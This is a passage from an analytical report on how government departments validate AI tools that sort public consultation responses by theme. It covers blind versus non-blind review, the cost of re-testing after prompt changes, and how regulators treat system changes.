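The figures from the water consultation fit this pattern. If one group kept Consult's mapping for 64% of responses, the other for 69%, and at least one of them for 83%, then both kept it for about 50%. The groups gave identical answers for 55%, so nearly all their agreement was on responses whose mapping neither had changed. Both groups changed the mapping for about 17% of responses, but made the same change for only about 5%.

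Beating the baseline is still informative, because a tool can fail to do it. In the double review of campaign answers, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, below the 0.48 they scored against each other. The reviewers started from Consult's ticks and changed them heavily, so they were clearly willing to overrule the tool when its mapping looked wrong.

CAT's blind evaluation provides a better comparison because the human labellers did not share a draft. On all eight questions labelled by online workers, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. Across these questions and two smaller sets of answers, the average kappa was 0.56 between CAT and humans, and 0.52 between humans. A tool can legitimately achieve this if it reads answers as most people would, while individual labellers differ from that common reading in different ways.

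On one question about national transport strategy, two of the department's trained researchers labelled 50 answers separately and reached a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.60 for CAT. The researchers had drawn up the themes and discussed new ones as they worked, so they shared an understanding that CAT lacked. Fifty answers to one question are also too few for a firm conclusion. But this result doesn't support the claim that CAT performs as well as experts, and it is the only blind comparison in which the humans were government researchers.

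### Do reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes?

The same researchers' results also hint at how much seeing someone else's labels matters. For two other questions in the survey, each researcher labelled all the answers to one question and then reviewed 10% of the other's work. Their agreement was 0.99, compared with 0.77 when they had labelled answers separately. Those two questions may have been easier, since CAT's kappa was also higher on them, at 0.83 and 0.90. Still, we would expect near-perfect agreement if people rarely change a reasonable label that is already there, even one chosen by a colleague rather than a machine.

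Researchers call the tendency to follow a computer's suggestions automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. He argues that the evidence shows people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift responsibility to the people who supervise them. He proposes that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and that the public should be able to review its justification.

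Many of the algorithms Green discusses inform decisions about individuals, such as whether to detain a defendant. Sorting answers by theme is a different task, and a wrong label does less harm, but his demand for evidence still applies. Counting how often reviewers changed a label doesn't measure how many wrong labels they left unchanged.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a text-labelling experiment that is closer to the British tests. The researchers gave some of the 410 annotators an LLM's suggestions for subjective labelling tasks and had the others work without them. Annotators with suggestions weren't faster, but they were more confident. They also adopted many of the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers scored LLMs against these labels, the models appeared significantly more accurate than when scored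 against labels people had produced alone. This is direct evidence that non-blind review can raise a model's score without the model improving.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. Consult's reviewers only had to click a box, which may have limited this problem.

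The participants in both experiments were recruited annotators, whereas the British reviewers included policy officials and social researchers. Officials know the subject and have more reason to care about the result. They may also want the tool to succeed because it saves them work. Neither experiment shows how large the effect would be for officials.

The timing data from Work and Pensions suggest that reviewers weren't simply approving everything. Even on answers they reviewed in less than five seconds, they made an average of 0.4 changes. They spent longer on long answers and on those that needed more corrections. The answers they reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, and most questions had at least seven common themes. A reviewer could notice an obviously wrong tick in that time, but could hardly consider every unticked theme with care.

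Evaluators can measure what reviewers miss by planting mistakes. For example, an evaluator could add 50 wrong ticks to a sample and remove 50 correct ones, then count how many the reviewers fix. If they fixed 45 of the wrong ticks but only 20 of the missing ones, the published recall was probably too high. One official who used CAT asked that the developers describe the AI's limitations so that reviewers could watch for its mistakes.

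### When the experts disagree

Experts can disagree about how to sort a response, even in a blind evaluation. "I'd happily pay if there were a bus" might be support for a road charge, a complaint about buses, or both. If two experts have an F1 score of 0.71 against each other, a tool that copied one of them exactly would score only 0.71 against the other. A tool therefore can't be expected to score 1, and a score of 0.75 might be excellent on a question where experts often disagree but poor on one where they mostly agree.

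How well Consult did in an early test depends on what its score is compared with. In 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the labels he or she considered correct. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser's labels 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. The two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. Consult therefore looks as good as a human if its score is compared with how often the two advisers agreed with each other, but worse than both if it is compared with how often they agreed with the senior adviser.

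When annotators disagree, evaluators can use the labels that most of them chose. The Department for Transport did this for most of CAT's blind evaluation, using labels that at least two of three annotators had chosen. This removes many careless mistakes, but it also removes correct readings that only one person noticed. A senior expert can settle disputes instead, though the score then measures agreement with that expert. Neither method produces a right answer when people disagree about what counts as a theme.

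Differences in the level of detail also cause disagreement. When the department tried CAT on old consultations, some human analysts had used themes as broad as "Benefits (general)", while CAT listed each benefit separately. The two sets of themes didn't match, although neither was necessarily wrong.

Evaluators often learn more from disagreements when they examine them one theme at a time. On the Scottish question where the top two themes changed places, theme A accounted for more than half of removals and theme B for almost a third of additions. This suggests that Consult and the reviewers interpreted those two themes differently. The officials could have rewritten the theme descriptions and run the mapping again, which would have helped more than knowing the average score was 0.76.

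### The case for showing reviewers the tool's answers

Non-blind review takes much less time than blind review because reviewers check ticks instead of labelling each answer from scratch. This is how the Incubator for AI could cover tens of thousands of answers. A large sample lets reviewers compare questions, themes and groups of respondents that a small blind test would have to lump together.

Showing reviewers the tool's labels can also produce better labels. People who work alone get tired and skip things. In Consult's early test, the two advisers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as leaving a response out or putting a label in the wrong place. A reviewer who sees a tick for "disabled drivers" may go back and find a phrase they had overlooked. Some of the extra agreement in a non-blind test is therefore legitimate, because it comes from reviewers correcting their own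 mistakes.

In Scotland, non-blind review also matched how officials used the tool, because they reviewed every response before relying on the results. The evaluators needed to know how much correction Consult's output required, and the review measured this directly. Reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged.

The match is weaker when officials plan to use the mapping without checking every answer, as CAT's users may. These officials need to know how the unchecked labels compare with those a careful person would have chosen independently, which only a blind evaluation measures directly.

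A department could get most of the benefits of both designs by hiding the ticks for a random portion of the answers. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 answers with the ticks showing and label another 300 from scratch. If the tool scores 0.82 on the first set and 0.80 on the second, the larger test is probably reliable. If it scores 0.65 on the second, the difference estimates how much the ticks affected the reviewers, because the questions, themes and people are the same.

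## What does it cost to repeat human validation after every change?

Suppose a department's tool passes that combined test, and a month later a developer rewords a prompt. The score now applies to a version that nobody uses any more, and even small edits can have large effects. The Department for Transport found that CAT's results were sensitive to minor changes in its prompts, and its developers had to rework the prompts and repeat the evaluation when they upgraded the models. An agency that rents a model can't always avoid upgrades, because the supplier may withdraw the old version.

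A simple formula gives the cost of repeating human validation after every change:

yearly cost = number of changes × (fixed cost of a round + people × cost per person).

The fixed cost of each validation round covers planning, recruitment, briefing and analysis. Each change also has to wait for its round to finish.

### The price of a reviewer's time

In the Work and Pensions test, reviewers checked 17,000 answers twice and 70,738 once, which makes 104,738 reviews. At the median of 19 seconds each, that is about 550 hours, or 4.4 hours for each of the 125 reviewers. The true total was probably higher, because a few long reviews raise the mean above the median, and 22% of reviews took a minute or more. If the fastest half averaged 10 seconds, the next 28% averaged 35 seconds and the slowest 22% averaged 90 seconds, the mean would be about 35 seconds and the total about 1,000 hours. (The three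 averages are assumptions.)

The UK government estimates that manual consultation analysis takes 75,000 staff days and costs £20 million a year. That is £267 a day, or £36 an hour if a working day has 7.4 hours. At that rate, the Work and Pensions reviews cost about £20,000 at the median time and about £36,000 at the higher estimate.

Human checking usually costs more than running the software. For the Independent Water Commission, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which would cost about £790 at £36 an hour. DSIT reports that initial testing suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods, which cost up to £100,000 per consultation. That comparison probably leaves out the reviewers' time, because £100,000 divided by 400 is £250, close to the cost of running the software alone. With the reviewers' time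 included, the water analysis cost about £1,030, roughly a hundredth of the £100,000.

Reviewing a list of themes takes longer than checking ticks. CAT's users reported spending an average of 160 minutes for every 100 responses they read, ranging from 45 minutes to five hours, and they often wanted to discuss a theme with a colleague. At the average speed, reading 120 responses takes 3.2 hours. One of the department's pilots had 19 questions, so reading 120 responses to each would take about 61 hours and cost £2,200.

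Neither evaluation reports how long blind labelling takes, but the Department for Transport's savings estimate suggests an upper limit. The department calculates that CAT saved about 15,000 hours on 200,000 responses, or 4.5 minutes per response. That includes drawing up the themes, so labelling alone should be quicker. At 4.5 minutes per answer, labelling 300 answers from scratch would take 22.5 hours, enough time for about 4,300 reviews at 19 seconds each.

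### The price of a panel

Online samples are cheap. Prolific requires researchers to pay participants at least £6 an hour and recommends at least £9. It adds a fee of about 43% for companies, or a third for universities and non-profits, according to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*.

Hewitt and colleagues used about 680 people to test each chatbot. If a session took 20 minutes, including the conversation, a company would pay £4.29 per person at the recommended rate, or about £2,900 before tax for 680 people. Hewitt and colleagues call their results a snapshot and want researchers to keep testing future models, so an organiser who relied on this method would have to pay again for each new model.

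Panels that meet in person cost far more per member. Suppose a citizens' jury of 20 people meets for three days, and the organiser spends £150 per person per day on pay, travel and meals, which comes to £9,000. Recruitment, facilitators and a venue might add £20,000. These prices are assumptions. A national citizens' assembly, with more members and several weekends of meetings, would cost much more.

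### Why one change can require many tests

A prompt edit that helps with answers about driving tests could make the tool worse on disability benefits. If a city wants to measure its tool's performance for every combination of topic, language and group, the number of people it needs is

topics × languages × groups × people per group.

The city needs 385 people for each combination of topic, language and group to get a margin of error of 5 percentage points. With three topics, two languages and two groups (disabled residents and everyone else), that is 3 × 2 × 2 × 385 = 4,620 people. At £4.29 per person, each round costs £19,800.

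The city can halve this number if it doesn't need a separate result for every combination. On each topic, it could recruit 385 disabled residents and 385 others, with half of each group using each language. It would then also have 385 people in each language, and would need only 2,310 people overall. But only about 190 disabled residents per topic would use the second language, so the margin of error for them would be about 7 points.

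The Department for Work and Pensions had to run extra rounds of human validation within a single consultation. Answers from the campaign website needed 7,500 additional reviews across three questions, and the check on late answers needed another 3,400. At 19 seconds each, these 10,900 reviews would take about 58 hours.

Components also affect one another. CAT found 75% of the human researchers' themes in the blind evaluation, and its mapping had a recall of 90% when humans supplied the themes. If the missing themes are as common as the others, the whole tool would find only about 0.75 × 0.90, or 68%, of the points the researchers found, which is easy to overlook when reading the two results separately. The Department for Transport cites an earlier experiment in which LLMs both generated and mapped the themes. The best F1 score was only 0.45, because missed themes led to further errors in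 the mapping.

Developers who change both components therefore need to test them together. This also saves a round of validation, but if the combined version fails, they won't know which change caused the failure unless they also test the components separately. If they change theme generation, reviewers may have to label the same answers again, because the old labels refer to the old list of themes.

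### A year with 24 changes

Suppose a department upgrades its models four times a year and edits its prompts 20 times. Four upgrades are plausible for a tool with several suppliers. Canada's innovation ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort responses to a consultation on AI, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. If each company replaced its model once a year, the ministry would have four upgrades to test.

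The table shows the cost of testing all 24 changes in full with each of three methods. The online sample has 385 disabled residents and 385 others, and covers one topic in one language. The expert review is the same size as the main Work and Pensions test and assumes the median review time.

| | Online sample | Expert review | Citizens' jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per round | 770 | 125 | 20 |
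| Cost per person | £4.29 | £159 | £450 (assumed) |
| Fixed cost per round (assumed) | £2,700 | £2,700 | £20,000 |
| Cost per round | £6,000 | £22,600 | £29,000 |
| Cost of 24 rounds | £144,000 | £542,000 | £696,000 |
| Length of a round (assumed) | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Length of 24 rounds | 48 weeks | 72 weeks | 192 weeks |

The fixed cost of £2,700 is for ten days of staff time. The three methods are used to answer different questions, so the cheapest can't simply replace the others.

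Prompt edits account for 20 of the 24 rounds, so five-sixths of the money would be spent on repeating validation after changes that might be as small as a corrected spelling.

### Delay

Time is a tighter limit than money. A team that tests one change at a time could complete only 17 three-week expert reviews in a year, leaving seven of the 24 changes unreviewed. With eight-week juries, it could complete only six.

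The online sample appears to fit, since 24 two-week rounds take 48 weeks. But changes don't arrive at regular intervals, and a team that is busy for 48 weeks out of 52 has little time to catch up after several arrive at once. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a test begins:

average wait = b × d ÷ (2 × (1 − b)),

where d is the length of a round and b is the share of the year the team spends testing. The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and every round takes equally long. Here b is 48/52, or 0.92, so the average wait in the long run is 12 weeks, followed by the two-week test itself. If the team could finish a round in one week, b would fall to 0.46 and the average wait to about three days. Shortening each round therefore helps much more than the totals in the table suggest.

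Several teams could test different changes in parallel, but each would test its change without the others, so nobody would have tested the combination that the department releases.

Consultations have their own deadlines. According to its *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence*, the Independent Water Commission closed its call for evidence on 23 April 2025 and published its final summary on 21 July. Its staff had less than 13 weeks to analyse the responses and write the summary. A three-week round of human validation would have used almost a quarter of that time, and repeating it after a failure would have brought the total to almost half.

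### Postponed fixes and tired reviewers

Waiting for revalidation also keeps known faults in use. Suppose CAT misreads sarcasm and a developer finds a one-line fix. The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, so if it used CAT for all of them, it would analyse about 13 with the known fault during a 12-week wait. Such delays also give developers a reason to leave known faults alone. Developers might stop proposing small improvements, or combine them into one large update that is harder to diagnose if it goes wrong.

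If a supplier withdraws a model, the department can't postpone the change. It has to finish testing the replacement before the old model disappears, use the replacement untested, or go back to manual analysis. An urgent upgrade would also further delay the prompt edits.

Each Work and Pensions reviewer spent 4.4 hours on validation. Over 24 rounds, that would become 106 hours, or about 14 working days, for people who have other jobs. Some would get tired or careless. The Department for Transport expects CAT to make fewer errors than manual analysis partly because it involves less human fatigue, and repeated validation would bring some of that fatigue back. Neither department's evaluation measured whether reviewers became less accurate over time, so the size of this effect is unknown.

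Panels would shrink with each round of validation. If 10% of a 770-member panel dropped out each time, only 68 people would remain for the 24th round. The margin of error would grow from 3.5 to 12 percentage points, even if the people who left were no different from those who stayed. They probably would be different, because people with little free time or little interest in AI have more reason to leave. The organiser could recruit new people for each round, but 24 rounds with 385 disabled residents in each would require 9,240 people, and a small city may not have that many who are willing to take part.

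Approval could also become a habit. If only one of the 24 changes is harmful, reviewers who check every change will approve most of them correctly, and they may start to skim. Evaluators could detect this by planting mistakes, though each one takes time to prepare and adds to the reviewers' work.

### What the savings can pay for

The case against full re-testing looks weaker when you compare its cost with that of analysing consultations by hand. The Department for Transport estimates that a medium-sized consultation, with around 15,000 responses and a million words, costs £80,000 to £100,000 to analyse by hand. It thinks CAT saves 50% to 70% of this, or £40,000 to £70,000. A year of expert reviews at £542,000 would use up the savings from about 8 to 14 such consultations.

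That is affordable for a department with 55 consultations a year, which expects to save £1.5 million to £4 million if it uses CAT for all of them, but it would make no sense for a city that runs one. The savings grow with every consultation, while the cost of validation depends on how often the tool changes, so organisations that share a tool can afford more testing than those that each build their own. But a shared tool also has to work on more topics, and full expert reviews on five topics would cost £2.7 million a year, more than the department's lower estimate of its savings.

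Those estimates may overstate the savings because the department compared CAT with a thorough manual analysis of every response. It acknowledges that officials sometimes analyse only a sample when a consultation is very large. Compared with analysing a sample, CAT would save less money, and part of its benefit would be that it processes every response.

The savings could also pay for people to check the results of each consultation. The department estimates that CAT saved £0.5 million on its first four consultations. Checking all 200,000 responses at Consult's median speed would have taken reviewers about 1,060 hours and cost £38,000, or 8% of the savings. This estimate is rough because some of CAT's consultations had longer answers. The checking would also be output review, from which officials would learn little about how the next version would perform.

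Failing to test has costs too. On purely financial grounds, a round is worth paying for when

chance that the round catches a serious error × cost of that error > cost of the round.

Suppose a faulty prompt spoils one consultation and officials have to repeat the analysis by hand for £100,000. The £22,600 expert review would be worth paying for only if it had at least a 23% chance of catching such an error, and few prompt edits are that risky. But if the fault went unnoticed for ten weeks in a tool that handles 55 consultations a year, it would affect about 11 of them. Repeating the work would then cost around £1 million, and the review would be worth paying for even with a 2% chance of catching the error. Officials might never discover the fault, in which case the department would not pay to repeat the work, but respondents would still be harmed.

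People can also lose trust in an organisation's results without anyone proving an error. The Canadian ministry received 64,600 responses to the 26 questions in its consultation. It said that human reviewers had checked its system at several stages to ensure it categorised at least 90% of responses successfully, but BetaKit reported that the ministry didn't explain how it defined success. At exactly 90% accuracy, the system would have miscategorised about 6,500 responses.

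The ministry also used AI to summarise 32 papers from a committee of experts. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared that summary with his own AI summaries of the same papers and concluded that the ministry had softened the experts' advice. For example, some experts had blamed slow procurement and delayed funding decisions for Canada's lack of progress, but he found no such admission in the ministry's version.

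Geist's comparison isn't evidence that the ministry's AI made a mistake, because it relied on ChatGPT and Perplexity, and officials may have softened the text themselves. He could make the comparison only because the ministry had published the experts' papers. It had not published the public's responses, so outsiders could not check its summary of them in the same way. The ministry could have had people label 300 of the responses without seeing the system's categories, then published the results and its definition of success. That would have cost about £3,500 at British staff rates, including the same £2,700 for planning and analysis.

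## Which changes should go back to people?

A department that can't repeat human validation after all 24 changes in a year has to choose which ones to validate. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a prompt tells the LLM to mark a theme when a response "mentions" it, and a developer changes "mentions" to "suggests". The tool might then mark support for cheaper buses in every complaint about low pay. Reorganising forty lines of instructions, on the other hand, could leave every label unchanged. The Department for Transport saw CAT's results shift after minor prompt changes, so even a one-word edit needs some kind of test.

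A better guide is how much the output changes. Measuring this requires a baseline, because an LLM can give different results from the same prompt. Suppose developers run the old version twice on 1,000 stored answers with 12 possible themes, which makes 12,000 decisions, and the two runs differ on 120 of them. If the edited version differs from the old one on 130, the edit has probably done very little. If it differs on 900, the edit has changed how the tool interprets answers. The Department for Transport reduced this run-to-run variation by fixing the random selection of data and the settings that control how varied the model's output is, and by running its tests several times.

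A large change in output could still be an improvement. To find out, developers need human judgements, though not always new ones.

### Reusing old judgements

In a regression test, developers rerun the tool on stored responses that people have already labelled. The Department for Transport used CAT's blind evaluation data in this way, and its LLM judge compared lists of themes after every change so that people didn't have to.

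Both versions process the same answers, so the informative cases are those where one version matches the human labels and the other doesn't. If only the old version is right on b answers, and only the new version is right on c answers, a standard test is

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c).

Chance alone rarely produces a z above about 2 or below −2. Suppose the old version is right on 760 of 1,000 answers and the new one on 740. If b is 60 and c is 40, z is 2, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the decline. If b is 160 and c is 140, z is only 1.2. The second case still deserves a closer look, because the edit changed the result for at least 300 answers.

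CAT's F1 scores in the blind evaluation ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across 11 questions, so an edit could raise scores on the easy questions and lower them on the hard ones without changing the average. Developers should therefore check each question, but this makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless edit has a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of triggering at least one. Cutting the rate for each check to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5%, but developers will then miss more small declines.

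Some responses are too important to average. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes guidelines for using AI in systematic reviews of scientific literature. Reviewers would start with a small set of studies that any search must find, and treat a search that misses one as a failure. A consultation team could do the same with responses that affected groups choose beforehand, such as a disabled driver's point about parking permits, and reject any new version that misses one, whatever its F1 score.

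Stored answers help less with a topic that nobody has labelled. For such a topic, developers can run the old and new versions on the current consultation and show people only the results that differ. Suppose the versions differ on 400 of 5,000 responses. For each of the 400, reviewers see both sets of themes in random order, without knowing which version produced which. If they prefer the new version's themes 250 times and the old version's 150 times, the edit has improved 100 more responses than it made worse, and the reviewers have read only 8% of the total. They can't tell from this comparison whether either version is good enough, because they don't see the mistakes that both versions make.

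Side-by-side runs also suit components that draft text, where there is no stored right answer. A panel can read unlabelled old and new drafts and choose between them.

### Deciding when to call a panel

Moghaddam and Alipour say a review team should compare its AI with human judgements again after certain events, including any change to the model, its settings or its prompts, a material shift in the documents it processes, and a rise in how often people override it. Even correcting a typo in a prompt would call for a new comparison, but this takes little work because it uses small sets of cases that people have already judged. A consultation team could likewise test every change and use the results to decide whether people need to look at it.

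The team should write down its thresholds for sending a change back to people before it sees any results. A city might convene a panel if a new version misses one of the responses chosen beforehand, changes which theme comes first, or lowers the F1 score for any group of respondents by more than three points. The three-point limit is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so people from those groups should help set it.

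Developers should compare each new version with the last one that people validated, not with the last release. Otherwise, 20 edits over a year could each lower the F1 score by half a point, ten points in total, without any single edit crossing the three-point threshold.

Quality can also fall when the team has changed nothing. Moghaddam and Alipour point out that suppliers can alter hosted models without notice, and that the material being analysed drifts. For instance, people responding to a consultation may start using a new slogan that the model misreads. A department can check for such problems by having people label a fresh random sample, blind, at fixed intervals. If a new kind of error affects 1% of answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Counting officials' corrections is cheaper, and a rising count is a useful warning, but a falling count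 may only mean that the officials have stopped looking closely.

Recruiting a new panel for each test that needs one takes time. A standing panel avoids most of this delay because the organiser recruits and briefs people once, then calls on them as needed. If the four model upgrades and two of the 20 prompt edits went to a panel each year, using the two-week online samples described earlier would cost £36,000 instead of £144,000. The average wait for a test to begin would fall from 12 weeks to about two days.

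The drawback is that members get used to the tool. After several rounds they may know how it behaves too well to notice what would puzzle a newcomer, or come to like the developers. The organiser can replace a third of the members each year and compare the new members' verdicts with those of the experienced ones. If the experienced members are consistently more lenient, they have served too long.

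Outsiders also need a way to find out what changed. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) presents a template for recording how stakeholders' comments affect a machine-learning system. The log starts with the state of the system before anyone is consulted and ends with its state after the updates. Each entry in between records whom the developers asked and why, what information they provided, what the people said, which updates the developers considered, why they chose one, and how it affected the measured results. The template explicitly covers prompt changes, which fit none of the usual categories of model update.

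For the road-charge tool, an entry might record that 12 disabled residents saw a draft list of themes, that five said the theme "cost" hid their point about parking permits, and that the developers split the theme. It would also record that recall for the permit theme rose from 0.55 to 0.80 while precision fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Barker and colleagues intended such logs mainly for developers and auditors, so publishing one would go beyond their main purpose. A public log should also list the changes that no panel saw, with their test results, because outsiders have most reason to question those changes.

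### Tests that people write once

People can contribute to a test without labelling anything after each change. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into AI, describes a platform for this, Weval, in *Democracy and AI*. Experts and community groups use it to write tests that anyone can then run on many models. For a test of advice on reproductive and maternal health in India, 20 medical professionals reviewed the questions, and the organisation SimPPL used the questions to evaluate models in three Indian languages. For a test of political bias, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 judging criteria.

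Tests like these can catch failures that developers wouldn't think to look for. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the project and local civil society groups asked models practical civic questions. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt described the local situation. The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that laboratories changed models and release plans because of Weval's results, but this is its own account.

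A city could build something similar for its consultation tool by having disabled residents write 50 realistic responses and mark the points that a fair summary must keep. Developers could rerun the test for every new version, which would take very little of anyone's time. But the test would reflect only what those residents cared about when they wrote it. If the city later replaced its parking permits with a mobile app, a tool could pass the old test and still summarize every response about the app badly.

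Reused tests also lose value because developers learn from them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt on the same 300 answers. All 20 have a true accuracy of 75%, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 300), or 2.5 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best version should score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, or nearly 80%, and the developer will see an improvement of nearly five points that doesn't exist. In practice, the apparent improvement would be smaller because versions tested on the same answers would share some errors.

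The Collective Intelligence Project plans a suite of tests for truthfulness and impartiality that would let laboratories "directly optimize for epistemic quality during training". If the tests measure those qualities well, training on them could produce better models. But once a laboratory has trained a model to pass them, a good score is weaker evidence that the model would do well on questions outside the suite.

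Test organisers can slow both kinds of decay by keeping part of the set secret, telling developers only whether a version passed, and replacing a share of the cases each year with newly labelled ones. The new cases also show how far the old ones have decayed. If a tool scores 0.85 on the old cases and 0.74 on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones no longer measure what they used to. The new cases can come from the quarterly blind samples, so the city doesn't have to pay for extra labels.

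### How three regulators treat changes

Regulators in other fields have had to decide which changes to an approved system need a new review. Their approaches differ mainly in who makes that decision.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to show in a conformity assessment that the systems meet its requirements, and to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act's 2024 text defines this as a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. For most high-risk uses, including those concerning elections, the developer carries out the assessment itself.

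These duties haven't started yet. They apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives developers a reason to release early and leave old designs alone. However, the 2024 text sets a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

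Most democratic components may never be classified as high-risk. The relevant category is AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), people must also be directly exposed to the system's output. Apps that recommend a party based on a voter's opinions are therefore high-risk, but software that only scans and counts ballots is not, nor are tools that research agencies use to analyse and present opinion neutrally. A consultation is neither an election nor a referendum, so a European version of CAT would probably fall outside this category. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft, so having officials check CAT's output would make no difference.

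Systems used around a referendum are harder to classify. Suppose a city holds a referendum on its road charge and offers residents a chatbot. The chatbot is not high-risk if it gives only voting times and neutral facts, but it is if a campaign built it to win votes. A chatbot that discusses the arguments with residents, like those in *DeliberationBench*, could shift many votes without anyone intending it to. Under the draft, classification depends on the developer's purpose, including how the developer advertises the system, and not on the system's actual effect. The draft also doesn't settle whether a component that helps a citizens' assembly word the referendum question is high-risk. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the draft's examples but wants clearer rules on when general-purpose chatbots are covered and which safeguards would exempt them.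 It expects a final version by the end of 2026. That version will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges.

In the United States, the federal Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems, and a manufacturer that modifies a certified system normally has to submit the modification for testing. The exception is a "de minimis" change, which doesn't materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation. In a 2019 notice, the commission extended this exception to some software changes. These changes must not alter the vote-counting logic, and an accredited laboratory must be able to review and test them in less than 100 hours. The manufacturer can propose that a change is de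 minimis, but the laboratory has to agree, and the commission makes the final decision.

The US Food and Drug Administration faces a problem more like CAT's, because manufacturers of AI medical devices want to update their models often. They can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell a device. The plan describes the changes they expect to make, such as retraining a model on images from another brand of scanner. It also covers how they will test each change and its risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and gets the required test results.

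| | Changes that avoid full re-testing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those planned in the first assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor intended purpose | Usually the developer |
| US Election Assistance Commission | Those with no material effect on the voting system | The commission, after a laboratory agrees |
| US Food and Drug Administration | Those in an authorised plan that pass the plan's tests | The agency approves the plan; the manufacturer applies it |

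The American medical approach would suit a consultation tool best. A body outside the department could not sensibly approve 20 prompt edits one at a time, but it could approve the tests and thresholds that all 20 must meet. The voting-system rules add a useful limit by never treating a change to how votes are counted as minor. None of the three regimes gives voters, patients or respondents a say in which changes count as minor, so a city that wants to give people that say would have to add it.

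### Four changes and one rule

A rule for democratic components could have four levels:

1. Developers run the regression tests and a side-by-side comparison after every change, and publish the results in the log.
2. Expert reviewers check the differences and label a small blind sample if the model changes or the output shifts by more than its normal variation.
3. A panel tests the new version if it crosses a threshold, if the component drafts text and the model behind it has changed, or if the component will handle people or material for which nobody has validated it.
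4. The people or body entitled to decide how a group makes its decisions must approve any change to how the component counts or weighs their views.

Suppose a developer corrects "mention" to "mentions" in a prompt. The new version differs from the old one on 1.1% of decisions, about as much as the old version differs from itself when rerun, and it finds all the responses that affected groups picked out. The team can log the change and release it without outside review. But if the typo was "now" instead of "not", correcting it reverses an instruction. The side-by-side run would show this, and the change would go to reviewers even though it altered only one letter.

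A new model version always goes to reviewers, even if it passes the regression tests. The supplier may have trained it on text that includes the stored answers, especially if the department has published them, so the team needs labels that can't have been in the training data. If performance on those labels hasn't declined, a theme-mapping tool needn't go to a panel. A drafting component still should, because only the people whose views it represents can say whether they prefer its new drafts. If the component also predicts how people would rank its drafts, as the Habermas Machine does, the team should test those predictions separately.

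For a new language, stored answers in English can only confirm that the tool still works in English. The Department for Transport used CAT on responses from Kharkiv, but government translators had put them into English first, so the good scores don't show that CAT works in Ukrainian. Native speakers would have to label a sample blind and test whether the list of themes includes their concerns. A panel of respondents who use that language should also judge the result. For literature reviews, Moghaddam and Alipour also suggest comparing the mix of languages before and after the AI filters the material. In a consultation, if 10% of all responses are in Polish but only 2% of those assigned a theme are, the tool is probably failing to process them.

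Reviewers can't settle a change of voting rule by comparing labels. Suppose ten residents rank three options for the road charge. Four prefer A, then B, then C. Three prefer B, then C, then A, and the other three prefer C, then B, then A. If the component counts only first choices, A wins with four votes. Under the Borda rule, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 13 points, while C gets 9 and A gets 8. The software applies its rule correctly in both cases, and no human label could show either winner to be wrong.

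Developers can still make the choice easier to understand by rerunning past decisions under both rules and reporting which outcomes would have changed and who would have gained. Residents, or an elected council, should then choose the rule before the next vote, while nobody knows which option the rule will favour. The same applies to small code changes, such as a new cut-off for discarding unusual ratings.

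### Who controls the thresholds?

A department that doesn't want a panel to look at its tool could write these levels so that a panel never does. It could set the threshold at ten points instead of three, or remove difficult cases from the stored set. It could also split one large change into several small ones, or describe a new voting rule as a technical fix. Any rules that let developers classify their own changes have the same weakness.

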